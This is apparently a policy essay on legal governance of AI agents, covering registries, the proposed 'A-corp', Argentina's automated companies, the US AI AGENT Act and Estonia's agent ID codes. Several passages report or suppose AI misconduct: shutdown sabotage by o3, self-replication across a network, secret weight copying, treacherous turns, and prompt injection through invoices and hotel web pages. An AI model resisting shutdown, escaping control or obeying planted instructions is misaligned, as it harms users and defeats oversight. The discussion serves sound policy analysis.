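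Registration could also cover agents run from abroad. Hadfield argues that a foreign developer would have to register its models to reach customers in the country, and the same logic applies to agents. An American mill would have to check any agent that wanted to buy from it, wherever the agent's owner lived. A foreign owner would also have to name someone in the country to receive legal papers, as foreign companies do. Collecting money from the owner would be harder if all their assets were overseas, but a bond like Werbach's would help.

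The harder case is an agent with no identifiable owner anywhere. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan applies five kinds of liability law to such agents and finds that each fails because nobody can be held liable. Her alternative, which borrows from the rules for ships, aircraft and motor carriers, combines registration and verification with proof of financial responsibility, records covering the agent's whole lifecycle and a power to suspend it.

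Strict rules could also drive agents elsewhere. Supporters of a Delaware plan for companies run by AI warned in Fortune (2026) that this business would move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure if it had no lawful home in the United States. Cryptocurrency would make the move easier. Hadfield and colleagues note that it has no identity checks and that nobody can reverse a payment. They suggest that developers train agents to refuse to use cryptocurrency without a person's explicit permission, but this would not stop anyone who retrains an open-weight model.

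An agent might also avoid registration checks by breaking into computers instead of dealing with their owners. Blycha and colleagues cite a simplified test by Anthropic in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight machines on a network in four out of five trials, though the researchers had made breaking in trivially easy. Under the architecture that Blycha and colleagues propose, businesses would refuse to rent computing power to unregistered copies or buy their work, and the copies could obtain less as more businesses did so. But a register has limited power over an agent that breaks into computers, because the owners get no chance to check the register first. Blycha and colleagues leave that problem to network security.

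## Algorithmic corporations owned by people and run by AI

Hadfield's register would give someone harmed by an agent a person to sue. Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, think the law will also have to penalise agents themselves, because owners often can't foresee or prevent what their agents do. Their paper *How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of company for this, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AIs would run. If the AIs broke the law, a court could take the company's money, leaving them without the means to do much else.

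### Thin and thick identity

In the story about the household with the slow internet connection, the investigators' only lead is an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", which approved one of the proposed connections and which nobody admits to running. It seems to have taken instructions from both the household's Alexa and MeshBoost, an outside network-mapping service that the small open-source agents consulted. The household's other AIs all report that they followed their instructions.

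Thin identity would tie the unidentified agent to a human principal. In one version of the scenario, a stranger has disabled the safeguards on a copy of GPT-7 and used it to hijack home networks, and an innocent Claude has fallen into the trap. In another, everyone meant well, and an agent assumed that the neighbours' routers were open to the public. A court can't decide whether anyone was negligent until it knows whose agent it was. According to the paper, people who use agents also risk being sued, which gives them some reason to keep their agents hard to trace.

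Thick identity means identifying a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects whatever caused the harm. The paper explains the need for it with the example of a Walmart employee who murders people. The law can hold Walmart liable if its managers encouraged the crime or could easily have prevented it. But it also punishes the employee, who knew the plan and could have stopped it with no effort. The paper argues that an AI agent is often in the employee's position. Its goals come from a mixture of training, the provider's instructions, the user's request and its own memories, which no person fully controls or observes. Many legal scholars would still put all the liability on people and companies.

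A penalty works only if the law correctly identifies what counts as a single agent. The authors illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, and the law needs to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to everything Betty does, and may give her own property to Betty before a court can seize it. To deter these twins, the law has to punish both, as if they were a single agent.

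The same goes for the household's assistant and its seventeen copies. If they care only that the connection gets faster, and not which of them speeds it up, shutting one down doesn't penalise them. If each cares only about its own assignment, penalising all of them for one copy's offence punishes seventeen that did nothing wrong. It is hard to tell from the outside which is the case, because two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals. Identifiers like those Chan and his co-authors propose would give every copy a number, but they wouldn't show which copies share a goal.

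### How an A-corp works

Suppose the bakery's owner sets up an A-corp to handle purchasing. Like other companies, it is a legal person that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The owner has to disclose who owns it, and a sale takes effect only once the sale is on the public record. The A-corp gets a unique number, which its agents present in every transaction.

According to *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a summary by the same three authors on CLS Blue Sky Blog, the government would also issue the A-corp a digital key when someone creates the company. The owner would then give the key to an AI manager, which could use it to do anything the company may lawfully do. An act would legally count as the A-corp's only if it had a certificate made with the key.

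The manager can give its subagents tokens, which carry narrower permissions. One token might let a subagent read invoices but not pay them, and another might allow purchases of up to $100 until Friday. When an order arrives, the mill's software checks that the signature is genuine and that the token covers the purchase. The mill doesn't need to know whether this is the same subagent as yesterday. If something goes wrong, investigators can follow the signatures from the token to the main key and then to the owner. Businesses already manage access to email and office software in a similar way.

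An ordinary employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp could not, because the law would treat anything an AI did with the company's credentials as the company's own act. This rule gives the manager a strong reason to guard the credentials, but it is harsh. If an attacker hid instructions in an invoice and the manager obeyed them, the bakery's A-corp would apparently have to honour the resulting orders.

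By default, the owner could lose only what they had put into the company. The paper argues for limited liability partly because it would encourage people to set up A-corps, and partly because making owners pay for harm they couldn't have prevented deters nobody. Courts could still take an owner's personal assets if the owner had left the company with too little money, mixed its funds with their own or used it to hide a fraud. Limited liability wouldn't protect an owner who ordered wrongdoing. The paper allows for stricter rules, including unlimited liability, if this proved too lenient. It sets no minimum for how much money an A-corp must hold, so a supplier owed $8,000 might find only $500 in the company's account and have to persuade a court to make the owner pay.

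### Would scarce resources produce coherent goals?

Forming a company doesn't give the AIs inside it a common goal. The authors expect one to emerge, for these reasons:

1. AI agents pursue goals and change their behaviour when the costs change.
2. Whatever their goals, they need money and computing power to achieve them.
3. They will hold these resources through A-corps, where courts can seize them.
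4. The AI with the key will therefore share control only with AIs that have the same goals.
5. A-corps that share control unwisely will run out of money and close.

If all this is right, the surviving A-corps will each behave like a single agent, and the threat of a fine will deter the AIs that run them. The argument doesn't require anyone to look inside a model or count the agents, but each of its steps is open to doubt.

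There is some evidence that agents respond to incentives. They already change tools when one is slow or missing, and in an online simulation, language models react to changing legal penalties. But a lawsuit can take years, and a subagent that exists for one afternoon only to get a dough mixer cheaply loses nothing if a court later fines the company. The threat of a fine is more likely to influence an AI manager that has been running for months and has plans the fine would disrupt.

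The need for computing power, which the authors call the resource constraint thesis, is the hardest step to dispute, since a model can't run without chips. But it matters who pays for the chips. If the bakery's owner pays the provider a monthly subscription, the agent will keep running no matter how little money the A-corp has. The owner can also withdraw the company's money or close it at any time. The authors recognise this in a footnote and suggest that owners might pay their AIs a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the money on goals of their own, though few bakeries seem likely to agree to that.

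Seizing an A-corp's assets is also a weaker threat if AIs can get resources elsewhere. The authors consider an AI that secretly copies its weights to an online folder. They compare the copy to DNA in a test tube, because it can do nothing until something runs it. They argue that sellers of computing power would prefer to deal with an A-corp because they could enforce a contract with it. But a seller who is paid in advance has little need for a contract, and an AI might use a stolen account or a sympathiser's computer. This part of the argument depends on how tightly governments control access to computing power.

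An AI must judge which other AIs to share control with. In one of the paper's examples, a Claude instance told to book a flight to Istanbul holds the key, and another, told to book one to Copenhagen, asks for a share of control. The two have the same weights but may have incompatible goals. The first could start by letting the second look up the price of a car to the airport, then grant it more authority as it proved reliable, much as companies do with new staff. Starting with small permissions would limit the damage even if AIs were poor judges of one another. But the proposal needs the AIs in charge to share a goal, so they must know their own goals and recognise the same goals in others. The paper cites research suggesting that models have some insight into themselves, but acknowledges that a Claude model's self-knowledge would give it no special access to the goals of an OpenAI model.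 Memory makes this harder because a subagent that deserved trust in March may by June have picked up notes and skills that change its behaviour.

The paper accepts that AIs will make mistakes and relies on competition to remove the A-corps that fail. It describes two AIs with conflicting goals and equal control, each rushing to spend the company's money before the other does. That company would close, but its suppliers might go unpaid. Competition also favours companies that make money, whether or not they obey the law. An A-corp whose AIs all agreed to cheat customers could be very profitable as long as nobody noticed.

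The argument is most convincing for a business that lasts for years and has a lot to lose, such as an A-corp that owns the goods in a warehouse. It is weakest for the small, temporary agents in the household story, although an A-corp would at least make them easier to trace.

The paper also suggests that A-corps could help with AIs that resist being turned off. It cites experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself", and models that already resisted did so more when told that the computer held their only copy. So it seems to matter what an AI counts as its own survival. Partly for this reason, Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, but the promise may not reassure an AI whose goals depend on its memories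 or on a particular conversation. The paper proposes training AIs as parts of an A-corp, so that they come to treat the company's survival as their own. Public records would at least show whether the company still existed. The paper acknowledges that an instance might still care about its own existence too.

### Why the authors want a legal duty

A-corps need a public register that lists each company, its owners and the public keys that match its private keys. A bank could then check an agent's credentials in a fraction of a second. The register could also list what each agent may do, such as spending up to $10,000 in one market until a certain date, so counterparties would know the limits of its authority in advance.

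Much of this exists already. Web browsers make billions of similar checks every day when they connect to secure sites. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, whose members can govern them through software, and the proposal presents the A-corp as a modest legal step beyond these. A-corps would not use the blockchain technology on which such organisations often run, because blockchain's designers wanted anonymity and independence from governments.

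The authors expect some businesses to insist on A-corps even without a new legal duty, because they want someone to sue if a deal goes wrong. They give four reasons why this won't be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it. Some agents will present false credentials. Money launderers and buyers of illegal goods prefer agents that nobody can trace. And many ordinary businesses would rather not check, because checking costs money and they can't be blamed for what they didn't know.

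They would therefore eventually require any agent that takes economically significant actions to act through an A-corp, and require businesses to check its credentials, much as Hadfield would. A business that failed to check could share liability for any resulting harm, and anyone who presented false credentials could face criminal penalties. People buying things for themselves would face no new checks. A lighter version would begin with fields such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

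It is unclear how much privacy owners would have. The paper compares the credential to a credit card, which a shop can accept without learning who the customer is, while the bank keeps the name in case investigators need it. But it also says A-corps publicly tie what AIs do to known people. If the ownership records are open to everyone, the mill could find out who the owner is by looking up the number.

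### LoPucki's objection

Other scholars have argued that companies run by AI would mainly help criminals. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) discusses companies and other legal entities with no human controllers. It begins with a 2014 article in which the law professor Shawn Bayern showed that anyone can give a computer program legal personality by putting it in control of a limited liability company (LLC). LoPucki's newspaper article, also titled *Algorithmic entities* (2018), reports a consensus among legal scholars that this breaks no law. The consensus may have been less firm than reported, since Bayern's *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) responds to doubts about his reading of the LLC statutes. Ordinary Delaware corporations are less flexible than LLCs because their directors must be human.

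*Algorithmic Entities* predicts that these entities will prosper first and most in crime, terrorism and other antisocial activities, because their advantage over companies that people control is greatest there. One such advantage is that a program can't go to prison. Legal identity would make matters worse by letting algorithms trade and build up wealth while hiding what they are. LoPucki also worried that such entities would move to whichever country regulated them least.

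Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would expose algorithms rather than hide them, because an A-corp's credentials show that AIs run it and its records lead to a human owner. They would discourage A-corps from moving abroad by making registration a condition of selling to Americans or buying computing power. Customers who wanted legal protection would add to the pressure to register.

This is a good answer for A-corps, but LoPucki was writing about existing types of company, which would still be available. Someone who sets up an LLC in Delaware doesn't have to name its owners. A person planning a fraud would choose an LLC over an A-corp, or pay somebody else to pose as the A-corp's owner. Requiring AI agents to use A-corps would make it illegal for an AI to run an LLC, but the authorities would still have to discover that one was doing so. Requiring every company to disclose its owners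 would do more to meet LoPucki's objection.

Argentina may provide an early test. On 29 May 2026, its government sent Congress a bill to allow "automated companies" run by AI agents. Each company would have to state in its charter that it is automated and include "Automatizada" in its name, and its assets would be available to pay for harm caused by its agents. CLS Blue Sky Blog says the naming rule labels these companies without restraining them, because the bill provides no keys, register or disclosure of owners. Someone harmed by an agent might therefore never find out which company it belonged to.

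Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, reports that the bill still required a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. That would help a victim who already knew the company's name. In August, while the bill was before a Senate committee, the governing party's Senate leader, Patricia Bullrich, responded to criticism by announcing plans to tighten the rules on responsibility. According to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), a person or legal entity would have to take responsibility for an automated company, which would rule out companies with no human involvement. If the responsible entity is itself a company, though, a victim may have to search several sets of records to find a person.

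### Feelings, sudden betrayal and loss of human power

Fines and prison work on people partly because people feel fear and pain, and the authors expect readers to object that AIs feel neither. They reply that their argument concerns only behaviour. An agent need only act in ways that tend to achieve its goals, as even bacteria do when they change course to reach food or avoid poison. This answers the philosophical objection but leaves open how reliably agents respond to a legal penalty that may arrive years later.

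A more serious worry is that an AI might behave well until it was powerful enough to do as it liked, which AI safety researchers call a treacherous turn. An A-corp could help such an AI by letting it build up wealth legally. Proponents of A-corps reply that a deceptive AI would seek resources anyway, and that it is safer to have them in accounts that courts can seize. An AI that can make steady gains within the law also has less reason to break it. Other A-corps, which benefit from a stable legal system, would have reason to help stop one that turned on people.

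The last of these replies assumes that the other A-corps have different goals. If most of them ran on the same few models, they might share the same hidden goal and betray people together. The paper mentions elsewhere that governments could require more varied training methods to avoid such a monoculture. Seizing assets is also of limited use here, because a deceptive AI gives no cause for it until it acts. By then the harm could far exceed the value of everything the company owned. The paper promises a response on catastrophic one-off harms, but its discussion of treacherous turns is the closest it comes to one.

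People could also lose power gradually, without any betrayal, as A-corps owned more of the economy. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has warned, in response to Argentina's plans, that turning AIs into companies would give them a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Proponents of A-corps answer that AIs are entering these systems anyway, and that registered companies are easier to control than anonymous agents. Without A-corps, they argue, much of the wealth from automation could go to the few companies that develop AI. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone. They could also keep AIs out of critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only if it had a record of trustworthy behaviour.

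All these measures depend on voters and their representatives remaining in charge. The authors say people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. But wealthy companies already influence politicians, and a rich A-corp might do the same, with its owner's approval or without the owner noticing. A ban on political spending by A-corps would be a sensible addition to the proposal.

### What happens when the AIs change

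An A-corp could replace the AI that runs it and remain the same company, just as an ordinary company can replace all its staff. If the bakery's owner replaced the agent's model, deleted its notes and installed a hundred new skills, the A-corp would keep its number, its property and its debts. The public record would have to show a change of owner, but not a change of model or memory.

This makes the A-corp useful for tracing responsibility. The mill could still sue it over last year's order, even if no part of the agent that placed the order remained. But the register would not show that the agents had changed. The entry would list their spending limits but no test results, so nobody could learn from it what the new skills enabled the agents to do.

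It also wouldn't show whether the new model had the same goals as the old one, although thick identity is supposed to pick out a unit whose goals last. The paper's reply would presumably be that a new manager inherits the company's money, and so has the same reasons to be careful with it. The new manager may be just as careful, but the mill might still be giving the A-corp credit because of how a different model behaved.

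## The AI AGENT Act in the United States Senate

The registers proposed by Hadfield and by Arbel and colleagues would need legislation. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, has introduced the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act (AI AGENT Act), which would create a narrower register. The bill would guarantee AI agents access to the largest online platforms if the companies behind the agents register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law.

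Warner's main concern is competition. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) calls the AI AGENT Act the first federal bill to deal with the power of AI agents. She says it aims to stop large platforms from supplying "double agents", assistants that secretly serve the platform at the user's expense. Under the bill, an Amazon customer could send her own agent to shop there, and if she used Amazon's Alexa instead, Alexa would have to act in her interests.

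Warner published a discussion draft for comment on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The two versions seem to be very close. The Senate's official record of S. 5051 lists the same titles, length (25 pages) and references to existing statutes as the draft, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the same main provisions in its analysis of the introduced bill.

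### Agents, platforms and providers

The draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* applies to "custodial user agents", meaning software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on the user's behalf. The authorisation must be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. The definition doesn't mention models, weights or training computation, so it would cover an agent built on a small open model as well as one built on the most advanced model. Warner's earlier ACCESS Act, first introduced in 2019, had a similar term but defined the agent as an "entity". The new bill defines it as software but still gives it duties.

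A platform is large if it had more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. The draft covers consumer services such as social media, online shops, personal finance and AI services. The flour mill that supplies the bakery is too small to count as a large platform, so the bakery's agent could order from it without anyone registering. A company whose chatbot has enough customers might have to give rival companies' agents access to it.

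Under the Act, the provider is whoever operates or offers the agent, including a person who runs one solely for their own use. Such a person would have to register with a federal agency before their agent could use a platform's interface for agents. Under Chan and colleagues' scheme, they would have nobody to issue them an ID.

They might avoid this by letting the agent control their ordinary web browser. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't address agents that use a platform "as" the user in this way. The bill assumes that agents will connect through a separate channel, where the platform can recognise them and shut them out. If agents can keep using the same access as human users, registration may be optional in practice.

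### Registration, certificates and removal

The FTC may let providers register by self-attestation, in which they declare their own compliance with its terms. The FTC or an outside certifier then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft doesn't specify what the evaluation must cover or whether agents have to wait for the result. Registration is the only stated condition for access, so a provider could probably start operating after making its declaration and continue for nearly six months before anyone checked it.

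It is also unclear whether anyone would examine the agents themselves. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a guide published by Warner's office, says the FTC would evaluate the registered agents, but the draft requires it to evaluate "the registration", which might mean only the provider's paperwork. The guide says registration is meant to keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, and mentions "This Is Your Digital Life", an app associated with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. A dishonest developer would be willing to attest falsely to its own honesty, although the FTC could later use the false statement against it.

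Outside certifiers could check agents more closely. The FTC could recognise organisations that publish standards at least as strict as the act's duties and periodically assess whether agents meet them. A certificate would create a rebuttable presumption that the provider complies, so anyone who alleged otherwise would have to produce evidence. A carelessly issued certificate would therefore be worse than none, because it would make a provider that broke the rules harder to challenge. No certifier could belong to a single provider or platform, or get most of its revenue from one. But a certifier that got a tenth of its income from each of ten providers would pass this test and still have a financial reason to be lenient, as TRUSTe was with its privacy certificates.

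The FTC would also set up a procedure for deregistering providers that break the rules or whose agents do. Platforms could then refuse entry to all of a deregistered provider's agents, but they wouldn't have to, whereas Hadfield would require it. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reported that the FTC could remove violators from its list but couldn't bar platforms from using them. A provider that kept operating without registration would still be breaking the act, and the FTC could seek penalties. Even without a requirement, large platforms would probably refuse most unregistered agents, since they have little to gain from admitting them.

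A platform that turned away a registered agent for security reasons would have to report its decision to the FTC, explain it to the provider and allow time to fix the problem. The draft gives 14 days in square brackets, which mark the number as undecided. The provider could also appeal to the FTC.

### Duties for the agent, penalties for the provider

The provider registers, but the draft gives most of the duties to the agent. The agent must protect the user's data, avoid benefiting at the user's expense and act with the care of "an ordinarily prudent person". An agent can't pay a fine and the draft doesn't make it a legal person, so without a further provision nobody would be answerable for these duties.

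Under the AI AGENT Act, a provider must take reasonable measures to ensure that its agents comply. If an agent shows "a pattern or practice of violations", the Act attributes the pattern to the provider, and the FTC can then deregister or penalise the provider.

The bill is less clear about what happens after a single violation. The section on deregistration refers to a provider whose agent "has violated" the duties, which could mean once. The attribution rule requires a pattern, and the guide from Senator Mark Warner's office also refers to "repeat violations". If the guide is right, a provider that had taken reasonable precautions could escape any penalty for one very expensive mistake.

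To find a pattern, the FTC would also need to know what counts as one agent. Suppose a product overspends once for each of 10,000 customers. That could be one mistake by each of 10,000 agents or 10,000 mistakes by a single agent. The draft supports either reading, because it defines an agent by one user's authorisation but also describes users choosing among the agents that providers offer. The FTC would presumably treat the 10,000 mistakes as a pattern, especially as the draft requires it to count each affected user as a separate violation when it sets a fine. Still, the draft has no rule for resolving this counting problem, which Arbel and colleagues describe.

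### A hotel in New York

Davis Wright Tremaine illustrates the problem of mistaken acts with the instruction "book a good hotel in New York". Suppose a traveller who expects to pay about $300 a night gives this instruction to an agent from a small start-up. The agent uses a travel site with 60 million American customers and books three nights at $900.

The duty to follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations applies most clearly. The start-up couldn't escape it by writing in its terms of service that the agent may book at any price, because the draft disregards terms inconsistent with its duties and doesn't let users waive those duties. The duty of care probably applies too, because a prudent human assistant would have asked before spending $2,700 of someone else's money.

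If the start-up earned a commission from the hotel, the agent may also have been disloyal. The guide from Warner's office says providers could earn money from affiliate links, as long as their agents don't put that income ahead of users' interests. That is difficult to check. Goodman notes that shoppers weigh price and quality against things like status and ethics, so an agent often has to guess what they want. An agent that books a five-star hotel when asked for a "good" one may have misunderstood the request, or it may have chosen the hotel that pays the best commission.

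Under the draft, the agent must record its actions in real time and show the record to the traveller on request, except for anything the traveller has told it to delete. The record would list the hotels the agent looked at and the booking it made, but wouldn't have to include the reasons for its choice. The draft gives no similar right to the hotel or the travel site. The records would therefore be more useful for settling a dispute between the traveller and the start-up than for helping an outsider trace an agent whose user has something to hide.

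If the start-up's agent had handed the search to another company's agent, it would have needed the traveller's express, specific and revocable permission, and the second agent would have had the same duties. The draft is less clear about subagents that the start-up runs itself. The restriction covers transfers of authority to "any other entity, agent, or artificial intelligence system operated by another entity". If "operated by another entity" applies to the whole list, the start-up can use its own subagents without the traveller's permission. If it applies only to AI systems, the traveller has to approve every subagent. The first reading is more practical, since an agent might start dozens of subagents for one search.

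The traveller could complain to the FTC, which could act against the start-up if it found a pattern or inadequate precautions. But the draft gives her no right to sue under the act, and it doesn't determine who pays the $2,700. If the hotel refused a refund, she would have to rely on existing contract and payment law.

### No capability test, and no rule for changes

Suppose this agent has booked modest hotels for a year. The traveller then praises an expensive restaurant, and the agent stores a note that she likes the best of everything, which now affects how it spends her money. Nothing in the draft would require the provider to report this change or register again. The same would be true if the provider added a tool or replaced the model.

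No provision of the draft requires a test of what an agent can do. Certifiers would carry out periodic assessments, and the FTC would have to assess compliance regularly, but both would check whether agents and providers meet their duties. The draft would still allow the FTC, in its registration terms, and certifiers, in their standards, to require tests or notice of major changes, though it doesn't oblige them to do so.

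The draft requires a platform to give reasonable advance notice before it changes an interface in a way that affects agents. It does not require providers to tell the platform when an agent has changed.

In one respect, the bill handles changes to an agent better than a register of capabilities would. A registered description of the traveller's agent would be out of date once the agent stored the note, but the agent had to respect her expectations before and after storing it. However, this duty may have little effect until the agent has made a bad booking and somebody has complained.

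Senator Mark Warner put mandatory testing in a separate bill, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, which he introduced on the same day. According to his office's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), that bill would have the National Security Agency lead tests of frontier models before their release and would create a public registry of those models. The two bills therefore separate models from agents, as Hadfield's two registers do. The AI AGENT Act would regulate agents without testing them, and the other bill would test models only before customers add their own notes and skills, so much of the weight-scope gap would remain.

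### Missing technology

Goodman is sympathetic to the bill but argues that the technology to enforce it doesn't exist yet. She says the bill calls for reliable records of what an agent did and why, a switch that lets users withdraw consent, and better security and privacy controls than any now available. Models' explanations of their own reasoning aren't reliable enough to serve as such records. When many agents interact, investigators may be unable to trace a bad outcome to any one of them.

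The draft requires a record of an agent's actions but not its reasons, which is less than she describes. Software can log bookings and payments without any breakthrough. But the FTC would often need to know an agent's reasons to decide whether it had been disloyal, so her objection applies to the duty of loyalty.

The draft gives NIST 180 days to identify open protocols, or publish model standards if there are none, for checking an agent's identity, limiting and revoking its authority, and auditing what it did. Goodman also thinks legal requirements can push technology forward if government has the capacity to support the work. The timetable is ambitious. Platforms would have to document their interfaces within 120 days, two months before the standards are due. The act would take effect within a year, even if the FTC hadn't finished its rules.

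### Mistakes and manipulation

Davis Wright Tremaine criticises the bill for not settling when an agent can legally bind its user, or how users, sellers, platforms and providers should share the losses when an agent exceeds its authority. The draft only sets up a working group of financial regulators and other agencies to develop proposals on harms from "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake". The group's task is to prevent harms to businesses and the government, so it is unclear whether its proposals would cover the traveller's loss.

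Other senators are considering liability separately. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced plans in September for a bill that would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill might help victims of a serious cyberattack, but it would rarely help someone whose agent booked an overpriced hotel room, because such mistakes rarely result from recklessness. At a hearing the next day, the law professor Paul Ohm argued that existing consumer protection and tort law could already hold AI companies accountable. He also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. This could cover honest mistakes too, but Congress would have to decide whether "developer" meant the company that trained the model or the start-up that built the agent.

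Prompt injection makes responsibility harder to assign. The hotel might have hidden an instruction on its web page telling visiting agents to book the most expensive suite. Davis Wright Tremaine expects sellers to write for agents as they now write for human shoppers, and doubts that regulators will easily separate persuasion from interference. The draft would place duties on the tricked agent but none on the hotel. A platform could also cut off an agent that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity", which might punish an honest start-up whose agent is easy to trick. A specific ban on planting instructions for other people's agents would be a useful addition.

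Davis Wright Tremaine also asks whether compulsory access would give attackers more ways into a platform. Platforms could reduce this risk by setting their own security standards for agents. The law firm thinks the July intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows why that power is important.

### Can the FTC do the job?

The FTC would have a lot of work. It would have to register every provider, perhaps including thousands of people who run agents at home, and arrange evaluations within 180 days. It would also hear appeals about blocked agents, review platforms' fees and handle complaints. In *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), Warner's office promises a system "swift enough to approve innovative user services or quickly curtail products" that betray consumers' trust. The system relies on outside certifiers to speed up the vetting, which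 makes their independence more important.

Goodman is more concerned about political influence over the FTC. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to fire members of independent commissions such as the FTC. She warns that the bill, especially its registration requirement, may rely on the agency being more independent than it now is. A president who controlled the register could threaten a disfavoured company's access to the country's largest platforms. The draft lets the FTC write the deregistration procedure, so Congress could lower this risk by specifying what evidence is needed to deregister an agent and adding a right of appeal.

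The bill is unlikely to pass soon. According to the Senate's record, Warner is its only sponsor and it went to the Commerce Committee. The committee's chairman, the Republican Ted Cruz, favours a "light-touch" approach to AI (Roll Call, 2025). In late September 2026, Cruz blocked another of Warner's AI bills when Warner tried to pass it by unanimous consent (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). If S. 5051 hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Warner will have to introduce it again.

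## State identity codes for agents in Estonia and China

Warner's bill would register the companies behind agents, but Estonia plans to start with the people who use them. Under the plan, which the Estonian government announced in June 2026, a person could get a second official code for their agent to act under. China published a national standard that includes identity codes for agents the same month. Estonia's code would mainly show whom an agent acts for, while China's seems to identify the agent itself.

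### From announcement to bill

On 16 June 2026 Estonian Prime Minister Kristen Michal approved a proposal for "an AI personal identification code" from Eesti.ai, an advisory board he had set up, according to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026). The government's press release, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), says the code would spare people from giving an AI assistant access to all their rights, services and data. They could instead limit it to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment or spending up to a fixed amount. At that stage the government wanted agents to act for companies and organisations as well as individuals.

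By September the government was drafting a law. Tähismaa (2026), in *Ministeerium*, reports the plan as the economy ministry then described it. Registration would be voluntary and open to Estonian citizens, people with a right to live in the country, and e-residents, who are foreigners with an Estonian digital identity. One person could register several agents for different purposes.

The ministry was also preparing three trials. In one, an agent would summarise ten years of a person's blood tests from national health insurance fund records. In another, an agent would file VAT and payroll tax returns. In the third, an agent with limited powers would pay bills through a bank.

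In October the ministry gave other parts of government 12 days to comment on the draft, according to Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026). Practitioners, state agencies and lawyers criticised it. By the deadline, no ministry had approved it, and the State Chancellery was the only government body that had, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarises a report by the public broadcaster ERR.

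By late October the plan had also become smaller. At first only individuals would be able to register, with one agent each, and the government would see how that worked before going further. This doesn't suit the tax trial well, because most businesses that file VAT and payroll returns are companies. A sole trader could use a registered agent for these returns directly, but a company director would presumably have to pass on their own right to represent the company. The tax office would then have to check both the director's authority and the agent's.

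The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November, but it becomes law only if the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, passes it. Teige (2026), in *Estonia’s Code for AI*, reports that the bill would amend the Public Information Act, which governs the state's databases, among other things. Supporters call the plan a bold step and critics call it a PR trick, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026).

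### Codes, credentials and mandates

Estonia already has much of what the plan needs. Every resident has an eleven-digit personal code, which state registers, banks, pharmacies and schools all use to refer to that person. The code isn't secret, and it appears on invoices and class lists. Knowing it isn't enough to log in or sign a document, because both require a separate credential protected by PINs, such as an ID card or a phone app. In *Built for Delegation* (2026), Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, compares the code to an address.

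Estonians can also give one another mandates, which are digital records of permission to act on someone's behalf. An accountant files a client's taxes under her own identity, using rights that the client has granted her. The tax office can therefore see that she isn't the client, what she may do and when her authority ends. Ilves found that he could grant more than 191 separate permissions for tax and customs reporting alone.

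Software can't hold a mandate of this kind. If the client's bookkeeping agent logs in as the client, the tax office sees only the client. The agent code would identify the software separately in the same system. In the design Ilves described in August, the code would look like a personal code but come from a distinct series, probably starting with 9. A separate register would link the code to the agent's owner, who could then attach mandates to it. Ilves was giving a personal view before the October consultation, so some details may have changed.

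Suppose the bakery were in Tartu and belonged to a sole trader. She registers a code for her agent and authorises it to pay bills of up to €100, an example the economy minister, Liina Vahtras, has used. When the agent tries to pay €80 for yeast, the bank recognises the code as an agent's, looks up the agent's owner, checks the mandate and makes the payment. When the agent tries to pay €400 for flour, the bank asks the owner to confirm the payment herself. If she stops trusting the agent, she withdraws the mandate, and the bank should refuse its next payment.

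The bank could also set its own conditions, such as a lower limit, or refuse to deal with agents at all, because a valid code would not give an Estonian agent the right to use any service. The AI AGENT Act, by contrast, would make large platforms admit registered agents.

A limit on each payment does not limit the total. If an attacker sent the bakery ten fake invoices for €95 each, the agent could pay them all without asking the owner, and she would lose €950. A daily limit would reduce the loss. The mandate limits the agent's authority, but it doesn't help the agent spot fake invoices.

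The Information System Authority (RIA) is working out how public services should check an agent's authority. Its project, described in *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, distinguishes between retrieving information, taking an action such as submitting an application, and obtaining a person's approval or signature. Permission for one should not imply permission for another. So an agent that may read the bakery's tax records couldn't file its VAT return, and an agent that may prepare the return might still need the owner to sign it.

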